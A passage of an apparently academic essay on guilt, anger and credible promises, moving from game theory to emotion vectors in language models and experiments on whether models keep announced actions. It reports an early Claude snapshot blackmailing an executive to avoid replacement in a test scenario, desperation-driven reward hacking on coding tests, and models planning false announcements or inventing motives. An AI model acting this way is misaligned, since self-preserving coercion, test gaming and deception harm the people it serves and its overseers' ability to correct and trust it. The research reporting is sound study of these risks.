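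A larger reward for intending to do something doesn't make it rational to do it. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) replaces the puzzle's perfect scanner with a fallible lie detector, and estimates that current methods are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. At 75 per cent, a man who truthfully says he intends to drink the toxin has a 75 per cent chance of winning the million dollars, and a liar has a 25 per cent chance. The intention is worth half a million dollars on average, but Wapner concedes that the action his model recommends is irrational.

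Gauthier judged the plan as a whole in his 1994 article *Assure and Threaten*. He argued that a person should carry out a plan if doing so leaves him better off than if he had never adopted it. The trustee who honours trust gets 10, and he would have got 5 without a believable promise, so by this test he should keep his word.

Carrying out a failed threat doesn't pass this test. An owner who retaliates loses 10, but he would have lost only 6 if he had made no threat and let the theft go. Gauthier accepted that retaliating is irrational by this standard. If he is right, a clear-thinking owner needs anger more than a clear-thinking trustee needs guilt.

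### Whether guilt changes the game

In *Emotions as strategic signals*, Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel (2004) argue that Frank's theory, particularly in its later versions, collapses into Gauthier's. They also endorse the economist Ken Binmore's criticism of Gauthier and conclude that games with constrained maximisers make no consistent mathematical sense.

Binmore's criticism in *Playing Fair* (1994) starts from the fact that payoffs in game theory represent everything a player cares about. A player in a prisoner's dilemma therefore prefers to defect whatever his partner does, and if he cooperates he is choosing what he wants less. If he bound himself beforehand, he is playing a different game, and the analysis has to include the move that bound him. Binmore also attacked the assumption that others can see a player's disposition, which he called the fallacy of the transparent disposition. A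 player who could choose how to appear would look like a constrained maximiser and then defect.

Frank's theory can escape the first objection if guilt changes the payoffs. Take the prisoner's dilemma from his population model, and suppose that exploiting a cooperator would make a player feel guilt worth 3:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Defect, feeling no guilt | 6 | 2 |
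| Defect, feeling guilt at exploiting a cooperator | 3 | 2 |

A player prone to guilt prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector. When two such players meet, they play what game theorists call an assurance game. Neither player has to act against his own preferences, and they can settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. The material payoffs, on which natural selection acts, are still those of the prisoner's dilemma.

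The two theories therefore offer a choice between emotions that change what a person wants and dispositions that make him act against what he wants. Binmore's first objection applies only to the dispositions, but his second applies to both, because a cheat might imitate either a conscience or a principle.

Frank replied to Ross and Dumouchel in the same issue of *Rationality and Society* with *In Defense of Sincerity Detection*. The title refers to the claim his theory depends on, that people can tell sincere partners from insincere ones, which the experiments described earlier support only modestly. Ross and Dumouchel answered him in *Sincerity is Just Consistency*.

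Ross and Dumouchel think Frank found a real phenomenon but was wrong to treat emotions as inner states. In their view, emotions are social signals that follow cultural conventions and help people agree on which game they are playing. Two traders who greet each other warmly, for example, might settle that they are dealing as partners, not rivals. Ross and Dumouchel accept that such signals can work as commitment devices in assurance games, but not in prisoner's dilemmas. Their position is closer to Frank's than it sounds, because guilt can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In that game, each player must still find out whether the other will cooperate, and a signal could help.

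### How much temptation each can withstand

A felt cost of *g* stops a trustee from betraying only while the temptation is below *g*. A trustee with an unconditional disposition to keep his word doesn't make the comparison. Both get 10 for honouring trust in this example, and the guilt is worth 6:

| Betrayal pays | After subtracting guilt | Guilt-prone trustee | Unconditional promise-keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
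| 14 | 8 | Honours trust | Honours trust |
| 20 | 14 | Betrays | Honours trust |
| 50 | 44 | Betrays | Honours trust |

Guilt that grows with the harm done, as in the guilt aversion model, would withstand more temptation. But in a 2007 article on the moral sentiments, the legal scholars Kaplow and Shavell assume that people can feel only so much guilt, that teaching them to feel it takes effort, and that nobody can teach a different amount for every possible lie. If so, guilt strong enough to deter everyday lies may be too weak to deter an exceptionally profitable one.

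The unconditional promise-keeper looks like the better partner, but it is hard to see how natural selection would sustain such a disposition. Suppose a trustee earns 10 by keeping his promise, while betrayal earns him 14 nine times in ten and 50 the tenth time. The trustor knows his type but can't see which case she is in. A guilt-prone trustee resists the smaller gain but not the larger, so he honours her trust nine times in ten. That is worth 9 to her on average, so she trusts him. He earns 14 on average and the unconditional promise-keeper earns 10, so natural selection would favour the guilt-prone trustee.

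If the trustor can see how much betrayal would pay, she won't trust a merely guilt-prone trustee when it pays 50. His average payoff is then 9.5, while the promise-keeper still gets 10. An unconditional disposition to keep promises is therefore an advantage only if trustors can see that the temptation is large and know that the trustee would resist it. They would have few chances to learn this, because both kinds of trustee behave the same way when betrayal pays 14.

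Habit might sustain some dispositions. Fessler and Quintelier observe that someone who sticks to a low-salt diet gradually loses the taste for salt, and that following a habit takes less concentration than departing from it. But they point out that habit doesn't help in this way with many important commitments. For a soldier in battle or a faithful spouse, breaking the commitment can remain as tempting as ever.

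Planning also requires some firmness. Michael's *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment* describes the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, in which intentions are useful because they settle a question. A man who has chosen the cinema over the theatre can go on to work out which metro line to take. If he reconsiders the choice at every step, he gains nothing by deciding. But if the line to the cinema is closed, he may be right to think again, and Bratman's account gives no rule for when to do so. An unconditional promise-keeper would never think again, so he would refuse the 50 but would also walk past a road accident to be on time for lunch.

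Guilt has the opposite weakness, because people can escape it without keeping their promises. The social theorist Jon Elster stressed that people can avoid guilt or talk themselves out of it. A trustee might avoid finding out what his betrayal did to the trustor, or decide that she would have cheated him if she could. If that excuse cuts his guilt from 6 to 2, betraying her is worth 12 to him and he does it. The *Golden Balls* contestants who chose promises they could later explain away may have been preparing such excuses.

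Elster also doubted that guilt is only an unpleasant feeling that people weigh against the gains from cheating. In *Emotions and Economic Theory* (1998), he imagined a pill that removes guilt. If guilt were only something to be weighed, a person about to cheat would buy the pill whenever it was cheap enough. Elster thought that anyone whom guilt could deter would refuse, because he would feel guilty about taking it. His guilt also rules out some ways of making betrayal easier, which makes it more like a disposition. However, many people who would refuse the pill will still accept an excuse for cheating.

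### Being predictable and being answerable

So far the question has been whether the trustor can expect the trustee to keep his word. Strawson's argument concerns what she can demand if he doesn't. Michael gives two examples that help to separate these questions. Roger is committed to birdwatching, in the sense that he reliably spends time and money on it. If he stays at home one weekend, he may surprise his friends, but he wrongs nobody. Agnes has made a commitment to pick Sam up at the airport. If she stays at home, Sam can ask her to explain herself and expect an apology.

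Roger is predictable, while Agnes is answerable to Sam. Someone can be answerable without being predictable. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* argues similarly that, for machines, conforming to a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. People hold each other accountable for breaking norms, so a responsible agent can make mistakes, provided that others can get him to recognise them and respond properly.

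Philosophers disagree about how a promise creates an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four main kinds of theory. Some hold that people have a power to bind themselves directly. Others trace the obligation to a social convention, to the expectations the promise raises, or to a commitment the two parties make together. None of these theories makes guilt the source of the obligation, though a theorist could still hold that only beings capable of guilt can take on the obligation.

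Passi (2023), in *Promising by Normative Assurance*, separates the obligation to keep a promise even more sharply from the prediction that it will be kept. T. M. Scanlon had argued that a promiser assures the other person that he will do something. In Passi's view, the promiser gives assurance about the normative situation, roughly about who owes what to whom. A notorious promise-breaker who promised Sam a lift could then give Sam a genuine claim to it but very little reason to wait for it.

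### Whether a machine can promise

For some purposes, a machine may only need to be predictable. *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (2014) treats promises mainly as a way to reduce uncertainty and manage trust. On this "non-obligationist" view, engineers can describe a network of artificial agents in terms of promises without mentioning obligations. For example, one program announces that it will deliver data by noon, and the others rely on it as far as its record justifies. The paper distinguishes such networks from human organisations, where people do have obligations to one another.

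Many philosophers think that promising in the full sense requires more than a reliable disposition. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes commitments as normative states that presuppose consciousness, not just behavioral tendencies. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reviews an argument, based partly on Strawson's reactive attitudes, that language models can't be accountable because they aren't moral agents. It agrees that accountability can't pass to machines, but objects that such arguments don't explain what is going on when people talk to them.

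A common solution treats the chatbot as a proxy, so that the company or person behind it makes the promise. Löhr discusses several versions in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. Philip Nickel calls it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for its promises. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, writing about assertions, argue that a speaker can be sanctioned only if losing credibility is bad for the speaker. They think nothing could be bad for LaMDA or Sparrow, two early chatbots, because such systems have no interests.

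This argument resembles the felt-cost view and has the same limit. If losing credibility isn't bad for a system, the threat of losing it can't explain why the system keeps its promises. But its developers might have trained it to keep its word, and someone could rely on that training without believing the system has anything to lose.

Löhr argues that the proxy view fails for assistants that keep learning from their users. If someone orders chocolate through a future version of Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But suppose Alexa promises to buy a new product when it comes out, and then doesn't. Amazon's technicians find no defect and can't explain the failure, because the assistant is still learning and they can't see how it reached its decision. Löhr concludes that nobody owes the user an explanation as a person who broke a promise would. Either we broaden the idea of responsibility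 to cover some chatbots, which he prefers, or we accept that they aren't really speaking and that we lack words for what they do.

The example shows that Amazon may be unable to explain a failure, but it could still take responsibility for it. A firm that profits from a learning assistant could agree to compensate users for broken promises whose causes it can't trace, or a law could require it to. Companies have no feelings, and lenders trust them largely because they can be sued. Compensation wouldn't provide the personal relationship that Löhr has in mind, in which whoever made the promise owes the explanation.

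Engineers could build parts of that relationship into a machine. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) treats answerability, responsiveness and proper record-keeping as norms that designers might specify formally. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) argues that in workplace chats with several people, standing, not rank, should decide who can release an AI agent from a promise. If an agent has promised a report to a junior colleague, a manager can't cancel the promise just by being senior. An agent could follow this rule whether or not it felt anything.

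Apologies are harder to build into a system. Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz argue in *Bullshit chatbot apologies* that a serious apology expresses remorse and takes responsibility, while chatbots merely echo what people say when they apologise. For a Strawsonian, the apology is empty because the remorse is missing. Someone who only wants to know whether she can rely on the system next time would ask whether anything in it has changed.

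One of Löhr's imagined assistants promises to be more careful about time zones in future, which would mean little if the system kept no memory of the conversation. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies an old principle from the philosophy of language, that a promise is defective if the speaker can't perform it, to AI agents that promise things their deployment doesn't allow. Such promises are defective from the moment the agent makes them, so neither guilt nor a disposition to keep promises could fix them.

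When an agent can keep its promise, its good behaviour so far is limited evidence that it will. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, distinguishes a durable disposition from outputs that merely satisfy evaluators. She argues that a system with a character of its own would need a history that persists over time, a self-model that ties this history to lasting values, and a body or something like one to regulate, so that things could go well or badly for it. On her account, evidence of a lasting disposition has to come from testing whether it survives disturbances, unfamiliar situations and changed incentives. An agent that has kept a thousand promises when it had little to gain by breaking them is like the trustee who has only ever been offered 14, whose record doesn't show what he would do for 50.

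## Emotion representations inside language models

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of human writing. An angry customer and a guilty character say different things, so a model that represents their emotions internally can better predict their words. Developers then train the model to answer as an assistant, and it may use the same representations in that role.

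Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They concluded that the model has functional emotions, internal states that influence its behaviour as emotions influence a person's, whether or not it feels anything. Such states might make a promise or threat credible, since Hirshleifer and Frank's argument depends on what guilt and anger make people do.

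### Finding the emotion vectors

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions. For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, which makes 205,200 stories. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). They ignored the first 49 tokens of each story, where the emotion might not yet be clear, and averaged the rest:

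guilt vector = average activity on guilt stories − average activity on the stories for all emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main patterns of activity that appeared when the model processed emotionally neutral text. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the model's internal activity. It activates strongly at points in a text where the model's activity lines up with that direction.

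Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activity while it runs, or subtracting one. Researchers change the activity and see what the model does, so steering can test for causes, unlike the brain scans described earlier.

In one experiment, Claude chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, a gain of 212 points would raise an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50 per cent to about 77 per cent, and a loss of 303 would lower it to about 15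 per cent.

### When guilt and anger activate

The guilt vector makes the model more likely to produce words such as "guilt", "conscience" and "shame", and the anger vector does the same for "rage" and "fury". To check that the vectors respond to situations as well as words, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages that evoked an emotion without naming it, and the matching vectors activated. In the message for guilt, a user had forgotten his mother's birthday, and she found out he had been at a party. In the one for anger, a coworker had taken credit for the user's work and won a promotion for it.

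Anger representations can activate while Claude considers its own response, not only when they represent the user's emotions. Anthropic's study summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a user who wants to keep young, lower-income customers engaged because they spend heavily. The anger vector activated throughout Claude's reasoning as it recognised that the request was harmful.

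The stories are weaker evidence than they seem, because a story about guilt will contain words associated with guilt even though Claude was instructed not to name the emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that simple word vectors, which give a word the same numbers wherever it appears, can also identify the emotion in such stories, even on new topics. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected a simple model of word meanings to reproduce much of the structure they found.

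As the dose of Tylenol a user reported taking increased, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, although the rest of the message stayed the same. Word vectors can't easily explain this result, and they can't explain the effects of steering.

### Steering towards blackmail

In one test, Claude plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles email at a fictional company. The emails reveal that the company is about to replace Alex with another system and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of trials across similar scenarios. Anthropic says that the released model rarely does so.

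Steering towards desperation raised the rate of blackmail, and steering towards calm lowered it. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that the rate was 72 per cent when the researchers increased desperation and suppressed calm, and zero when they did the reverse. Steering away from calm also produced outbursts such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

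Whether an emotion is pleasant doesn't explain these effects. Williams (*Do bots feel bad?*, 2026) notes that steering towards either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail. Reducing nervousness increased it, which suggests that nervousness had been restraining the model. Of these results, this is the closest to how guilt is supposed to restrain a trustee, although a nervous person may fear the consequences for himself and feel nothing about the victim.

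Desperation also increased reward hacking, in which a model passes the tests for a task without doing the task properly. In one example, Claude had to write a program that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The desperation vector became more active with each failure. Claude then noticed that the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property, and used a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. Across a set of similar tasks, steering towards desperation increased such cheating and steering towards calm reduced it.

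Reward hacking has something in common with breaking a promise, since a contractor who fools the inspector is breaking his word. But neither the paper's abstract nor Anthropic's summary mentions a test of whether steering towards guilt makes Claude keep promises. The abstract lists effects on preferences, reward hacking, blackmail and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

### Anger that destroys its own threat

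Moderate steering towards anger made the model more likely to resort to blackmail. With strong steering, the model told the whole company about the executive's affair, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat.

Like the angry owner in the theft game, the model harmed its target even though doing so left it worse off. Such harm deters only if it depends on what the target does. Suppose the executive would lose 10 if exposed and 6 if he kept Alex. If Alex will expose him only for going ahead with the replacement, he does better to back down and lose 6. If Alex will expose him anyway, he loses 16 by backing down and 10 by going ahead, so he goes ahead. The strongly angry model harmed its target whatever he chose, so its behavior was closer to hatred in Hirshleifer's theory.

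The experiment also covered an earlier stage of the dispute than the theory does. The blackmail rate measures how often the model made a threat, not whether it would carry one out, and the executive never had a chance to refuse. He also could not have known that researchers had made the model angry, so its anger could not have influenced him beforehand. To test the theory, researchers could have him reject the blackmail and then see whether an angry model exposes him more often than a calm one.

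### Whose emotion it is and how long it lasts

Emotion vectors represent the emotion most relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, they represent her grief, and may go back to representing Claude's own reactions when the story ends. Williams reports that the model has one set of vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other party. The model uses the same two sets for the user, the assistant and fictional characters.

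Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity. However, a language model can draw on earlier parts of a conversation whenever it produces a new token, so it could keep track of an emotion by returning to the text that provoked it.

In two versions of one conversation, a user described an anniversary party in the same words, after saying that his marriage had been going well in one version and badly in the other. Just before Claude answered, the "happy" vector was considerably more active in the version where the marriage had been going well. Across eight other conversations, vector activity during Claude's reply correlated more strongly with activity just before the reply (0.87) than with activity at the end of the user's message (0.59). The model therefore seems to prepare the emotional tone of a reply before writing it.

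The vectors come from initial training on human writing, but training Claude as an assistant changed how strongly they activate. Anthropic reports that "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" became more active, while "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" became less active. According to Williams, "spiteful" also became less active, and the changes were similar for everyday and dangerous situations. A developer's choices therefore partly determine how angry an assistant can become, even if the developer never meant to change its anger.

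### Studies of open models

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's internal activity, so other researchers have turned to models that anyone can download. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) followed the published method as closely as possible on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B without assistant training. He used the same 171 words and had Claude write 205,200 new stories.

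In both models, the vectors differed most in how pleasant the emotions are. Their positions on that scale correlated with people's pleasantness ratings at 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude. The second-largest difference was emotional intensity, but Hollowell does not count this result as replicated because it matched people's ratings only when he used all 171 emotions and looked at later stages of the model's processing.

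Gemma failed his strict version of the 12-message test because the intended emotion's vector was never the most active. After he corrected for differences in the vectors' usual levels, the intended emotion was always among the top 15, but he chose that correction after seeing the failure. He also measured activity at the end of the user's message, where Claude's vectors had also been less informative. He did not try steering. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three other open models also organise emotions by pleasantness and intensity.

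Steering works on open models, though less predictably. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed the target emotion's activation in the expected direction in all nine models tested. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered small models while the models made choices in scenarios based on seven kinds of game, including trust and ultimatum games. They used anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise, but not guilt.

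In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the more responsive models, steering moved the ultimatum responder's choices in the direction that research on people predicts. The average shift was 32 per cent of the possible range when the model reasoned step by step and 16 per cent when it didn't. The trustee's choices moved only about 4 per cent in the predicted direction. In the Gemma models, steering changed choices but did not make them more like those of emotional people.

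Lin and colleagues also steered with random vectors, which changed choices about as much as the emotion vectors did. In Qwen2.5-0.5B with step-by-step reasoning, both shifted choices by about 38 per cent of the possible range. The net shift in the predicted direction was about 6 per cent for emotion vectors and 1 per cent for random ones. Much of the effect could therefore come from disturbing the model in any way, and a steering study without this comparison may overstate the role of emotions.

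*Social Priors* (2026) found that stronger steering along emotion directions changed transfers in trust games more in a larger model, Qwen3-32B. It did not establish that any particular emotion was responsible.

### The dispute over functional emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results don't show that Claude feels anything, and that its functional emotions may work very differently from human ones. They also say emotions have no special status in the model, since the same method could find vectors for hunger or physical soreness.

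Goldenberg and Gross think that even "functional emotions" is too strong a term. In their view, emotions help people interpret a situation and then reorganise how they respond to it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They accept that Claude detects what is emotionally significant, but see no sign that this reorganises its processing. The network performs the same fixed sequence of operations for each token, and an emotion vector influences the output in the same way as any other feature of the text.

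They also object that each emotion has a consistent vector in Claude, while studies find that human brain activity varies between people and between instances of the same emotion. The vectors can't settle this point, because averaging 1,200 stories produces a single vector for each emotion however much the stories differ.

A trustor does not need most of this reorganisation, as long as the trustee keeps his promise. But lasting changes in motivation could help explain how human guilt persists until the time comes to act. If Claude lacks such changes, there would be less reason to think that a similar state in Claude could back a promise.

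Williams asks whether models have states that play the role of pleasant or unpleasant feelings. He accepts that researchers have found internal states that respond to appropriate situations, vary in strength and affect behaviour, but he thinks these could be judgements about what a character feels. Judging that a friend is upset is different from being upset, and Claude's use of the same vectors for itself and others fits judging at least as well as feeling.

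He also points out that people normally try to end unpleasant states, as when they take a painkiller for a headache. None of the studies he reviews tested whether a model would act to change its own state. The closest study, by Ren and colleagues, gave models a way to end a conversation. The models tended to leave conversations that they would have said made them less happy. But a model might also leave because it had learned that a topic was inappropriate, and this tendency was much weaker in some models than in others.

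Zare accepts that Claude's emotion representations influence its behaviour but doubts that they amount to emotions of its own. She thinks shame is especially demanding because it requires a self with a past that others can expose and a standing it can lose. A model can write convincingly about shame without either. She cites evidence that the values models express become less stable as conversations get longer, and that researchers can adjust a model's character traits by steering. She sees a model's persona as more like a setting that others control than a commitment the model maintains.

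### Whether these states could back a promise or threat

An emotion can make a promise credible only if breaking the promise triggers it. The guilt vector activates when a user forgets his mother's birthday, but none of the examples involves a promise that Claude itself broke, so this condition is untested for guilt. The evidence is better for anger, because the anger vector activates when Claude recognises a harmful request. But this is anger on behalf of others, and a threat to retaliate depends on anger at being wronged oneself, so the evidence supports only part of what a credible threat requires.

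The emotion must also outweigh the gain from breaking the promise or dropping the threat. Steering with a strong enough vector can change what a model does, but researchers choose the strength. They would need to measure how active the guilt vector becomes without steering and test whether the model keeps its promises as the gain from breaking them grows.

It isn't clear that models weigh such losses and gains on a single scale. According to Williams, Gilg and colleagues found a vector that tracks how much a model prefers each option. Steering with this vector changed the choices of Gemma-3-27B but not those of the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Removing the vector barely changed ordinary choices, so it can be only part of how the model chooses.

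To make promises and threats credible, guilt and anger must also keep their influence when someone reconsiders. Lin and colleagues compared steering with and without step-by-step reasoning in 23 models, and in 18 of them steering changed choices more when the model reasoned. This may not mean that reasoning strengthens an emotion's influence, because they kept adding the emotion vector at every token, so the model could not remove it by reasoning. When they prompted models to reconsider choices that emotion seemed to have influenced, the effect of steering shrank slightly. No one has yet tested whether an emotion that arises without steering would survive reconsideration.

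Claude doesn't meet the requirement that the emotion last until the time to act, at least not in the way a person does. It has no persistent emotional state to keep it angry for a month. Within a conversation, it can reread its earlier promise, and that might activate guilt again before it acts. To do the same in a later conversation, it would need some form of stored memory. Zare distinguishes retrieving a record of past events from letting those events change what an agent values. An assistant could look up its promise and still give it no weight.

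Finally, an emotion can make a promise or threat credible only if other people can recognise it. A user sees only what the model writes, which can be misleading. When researchers steered Claude towards desperation, it sometimes cheated while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical. Anthropic suggests that developers could monitor the model's emotion vectors for early signs of misbehaviour, and warns that training a model not to express emotions might teach it to hide them.

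A developer who monitors the vectors has better evidence than a user, so this condition is partly met for developers and unmet for most other people. Even a developer would have to work out whether an active guilt vector represented Claude's guilt or someone else's. A user who relied on the developer's reading would also have to trust that nobody would later suppress the guilt by steering the model.

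## Language models in promise games

The studies of emotion vectors did not test whether guilt makes a model keep its word. Researchers can still put a model in a game, give it a reason to break its word and see whether it does. A trustor could use the results to decide whether to rely on the model without knowing anything about its internal states.

### Announcements the model did not make

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in six one-shot games for three, four or five players. Each model read the rules, an announcement it had supposedly made and the other players' announcements, then chose an action in private. The other players were imaginary, so the researchers could try every combination of announcements. They gave each model each scenario five times and used its most common answer.

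On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Google's Gemini 3 Flash departed most often (68.2 per cent), and Qwen3-30B, a small model made by Alibaba, least often (29.4 per cent). GPT-5 departed in 63.9 per cent of scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the average. Qwen3-30B was also the least consistent, giving the same answer all five times in only 22 per cent of scenarios, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

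Shi and colleagues call every departure a lie, but they sort departures by who would benefit if the other players did what they announced. The last column shows how often the models made each kind when they had the chance.

| Kind of departure | Model's own payoff | Effect on the group | How often models made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | None or good | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Higher | Bad | 38.4% |
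| Altruistic | Same or lower | Good | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Same or lower | None or bad | 19.3% |

In one of the games, three fishermen share a lake and each decides to catch between 0 and 5 fish. If they catch more than 9 in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. Suppose the model has announced 2 and each of the others has announced 4:

| Model's catch | Total | Model gets | Each of the others gets | Kind |
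|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | Altruistic |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4 | Win-win |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Keeps to the announcement |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 11 to 13 | 0 | 0 | Changes nothing |

If the model keeps to its announcement, it ruins all three fishermen. If it catches 1 fish instead, everyone is better off, and nobody has reason to complain. But if each fisherman had announced 3 fish, a model that took a fourth would destroy the lake and its own catch, which counts as sabotage.

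The public goods game clearly shows how a player can gain by breaking a promise at the others' expense. Each player has 5 tokens, and the common pot grows by half before being split equally. In a group of three, a player who announces a contribution of 5 but gives nothing ends up with 2.5 more tokens than if they had kept their word, and each of the others loses 2.5.

Models are more willing to break their word at others' expense than the averages suggest. Those averages put them at about half as willing to break a promise when it harms others. In the public goods game and the Diner's Dilemma, in which diners split a bill equally whatever they order, breaking a promise for profit always harms the group. The results for three players imply that the models took roughly two-thirds of their chances to do so. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B took all of them.

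### What ignoring the announcement would look like

If each possible announcement comes up equally often, as the numbers of scenarios imply, a player that ignored its own announcement would depart from it in 66.7 per cent of scenarios on average. In the three games with two actions, it would match its announcement by chance half the time and depart from it in the other 50 per cent of scenarios. In the three games with six actions, it would match one time in six and depart in 83.3 per cent.

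GPT-5-mini scored exactly 66.7 per cent, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash came close. These three models behaved much as if they had chosen the best response to the other players' announcements and ignored their own. The average across all nine models is 10 points lower, so the other models' own announcements had some influence on their actions. Qwen3-30B never departed from its announcement in the public goods game, where giving nothing always pays best.

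Claude Sonnet 4.5 took its announcement into account in a stranger way. In the three-player El Farol Bar game, where players enjoy going to a bar only if fewer than half of them go, Claude did the opposite of its announcement in every scenario. In the fishing game, it once explained, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". The researchers had written that announcement, so Claude made up the motive.

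### Departures the model doesn't mention

Guilt about breaking a promise can restrain a trustee only if he realises that he would be breaking one. To see whether the models showed this awareness, Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 departures from announced actions and rate each from 1 to 5. In 54 per cent, the reasoning either didn't mention the announcement or mentioned it with no sign that the model was departing from it. Another 30 per cent described the change in neutral terms such as "reconsidering". Only the remaining 16 per cent used words such as "betray" or discussed strategy.

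Models with similar departure rates differed widely in how often they acknowledged their departures. GPT-5-nano failed to acknowledge 89 per cent of its departures, compared with 29 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21 per cent for Qwen3-235B. Shi and colleagues conclude that most departures look more like unreflective pursuit of a payoff than deliberate deception.

The ratings may miss cases where a model considered its announcement, because the prompt asked for only brief reasoning and some developers filter the reasoning that outsiders see. The visible reasoning can also contradict the model's choice. In one published example, Qwen3-30B wrote that catching more than 0 fish "would violate my promise" and settled on 0, but its recorded catch was 5.

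The experiment also differs from human promising in more basic ways. The models had not made the announcements, and no other player had heard them, so nobody could be disappointed. The rules ended with "Your goal is to maximize your final payout", and the prompt never called the announcement a promise. People might act much the same way in that position. Vanberg's deciders were no more generous to a new partner who had received a promise from someone else than to one who had not.

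### Announcements of their own

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models write their own announcements. They used the same six games, with groups of five models playing ten rounds. In each round, every model first wrote a private plan for what it would do and announce. The models then made their announcements in turn and chose their actions. Afterwards, they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each player. They read those ratings before planning the next round.

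The models were Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When all five players in a group were copies of the same model, they departed from their announcements this often:

| Game | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 26.7% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | 36.6% | 49.3% | 98.6% |
| Fishing | 53.8% | 74.2% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 61.9% | 29.2% | 65.7% |
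| Public goods | 19.8% | 25.5% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | 0.0% | 15.3% | 25.0% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude always kept its word in the Weakest Link game, but a purely selfish player who expected the others to keep theirs would have done the same. Players in that game choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice their own. If the other four choose 5, a player earns 5 by also choosing 5 but only 4 by choosing 4.

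In most departures, the model's private plan was already to announce one action and take another. This was true of about 79 per cent of departures across all 18 combinations of model and game, and of at least 98 per cent for every model in the Diner's Dilemma. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses heavily unless at least one player volunteers. GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5 per cent of its departures there, and it departed more often as the rounds went on.

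Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect how a model reaches its choice. Their prompts may also have encouraged false announcements. In the planning prompt, they asked separately what the model would do and what it would say. In the final prompt, they asked for its "ACTUAL action", in capitals, and told it again to maximise its outcome.

### Becoming honest without becoming cooperative

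In the Diner's Dilemma, an expensive dish gives the person who orders it 10 units of enjoyment and adds 8 to the bill. A cheap dish gives 5 and adds 2. When five diners split the bill equally, someone who switches from cheap to expensive gains 5 in enjoyment and pays only 1.2 more, so they are 3.8 better off whatever the others order. The switch costs each of the other four 1.2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner gets 3, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gets 2.

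In the first round, every Claude announced one dish and ordered the other. Only 6 per cent did so in the second round, and between 12 and 28 per cent in later rounds. Claude had apparently stopped announcing the cheap dish and started to admit that it would order the expensive one, rather than learned to keep its promises. The average payoff was 2.00 in the first round and almost exactly 2.00 in every later one, which is what diners get when they all order the expensive dish.

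GPT-5.2 changed in a similar way in the public goods game. Its departures fell from 97 to 5 per cent over ten rounds, while its payoffs ended at about 5, which is what players get when nobody contributes. Claude became both more honest and somewhat more cooperative in the same game. Its departures fell from 100 to 8 per cent and its payoffs rose from 5 to 6.07, which implies that each player was contributing about 2 of its 5 tokens by the last round.

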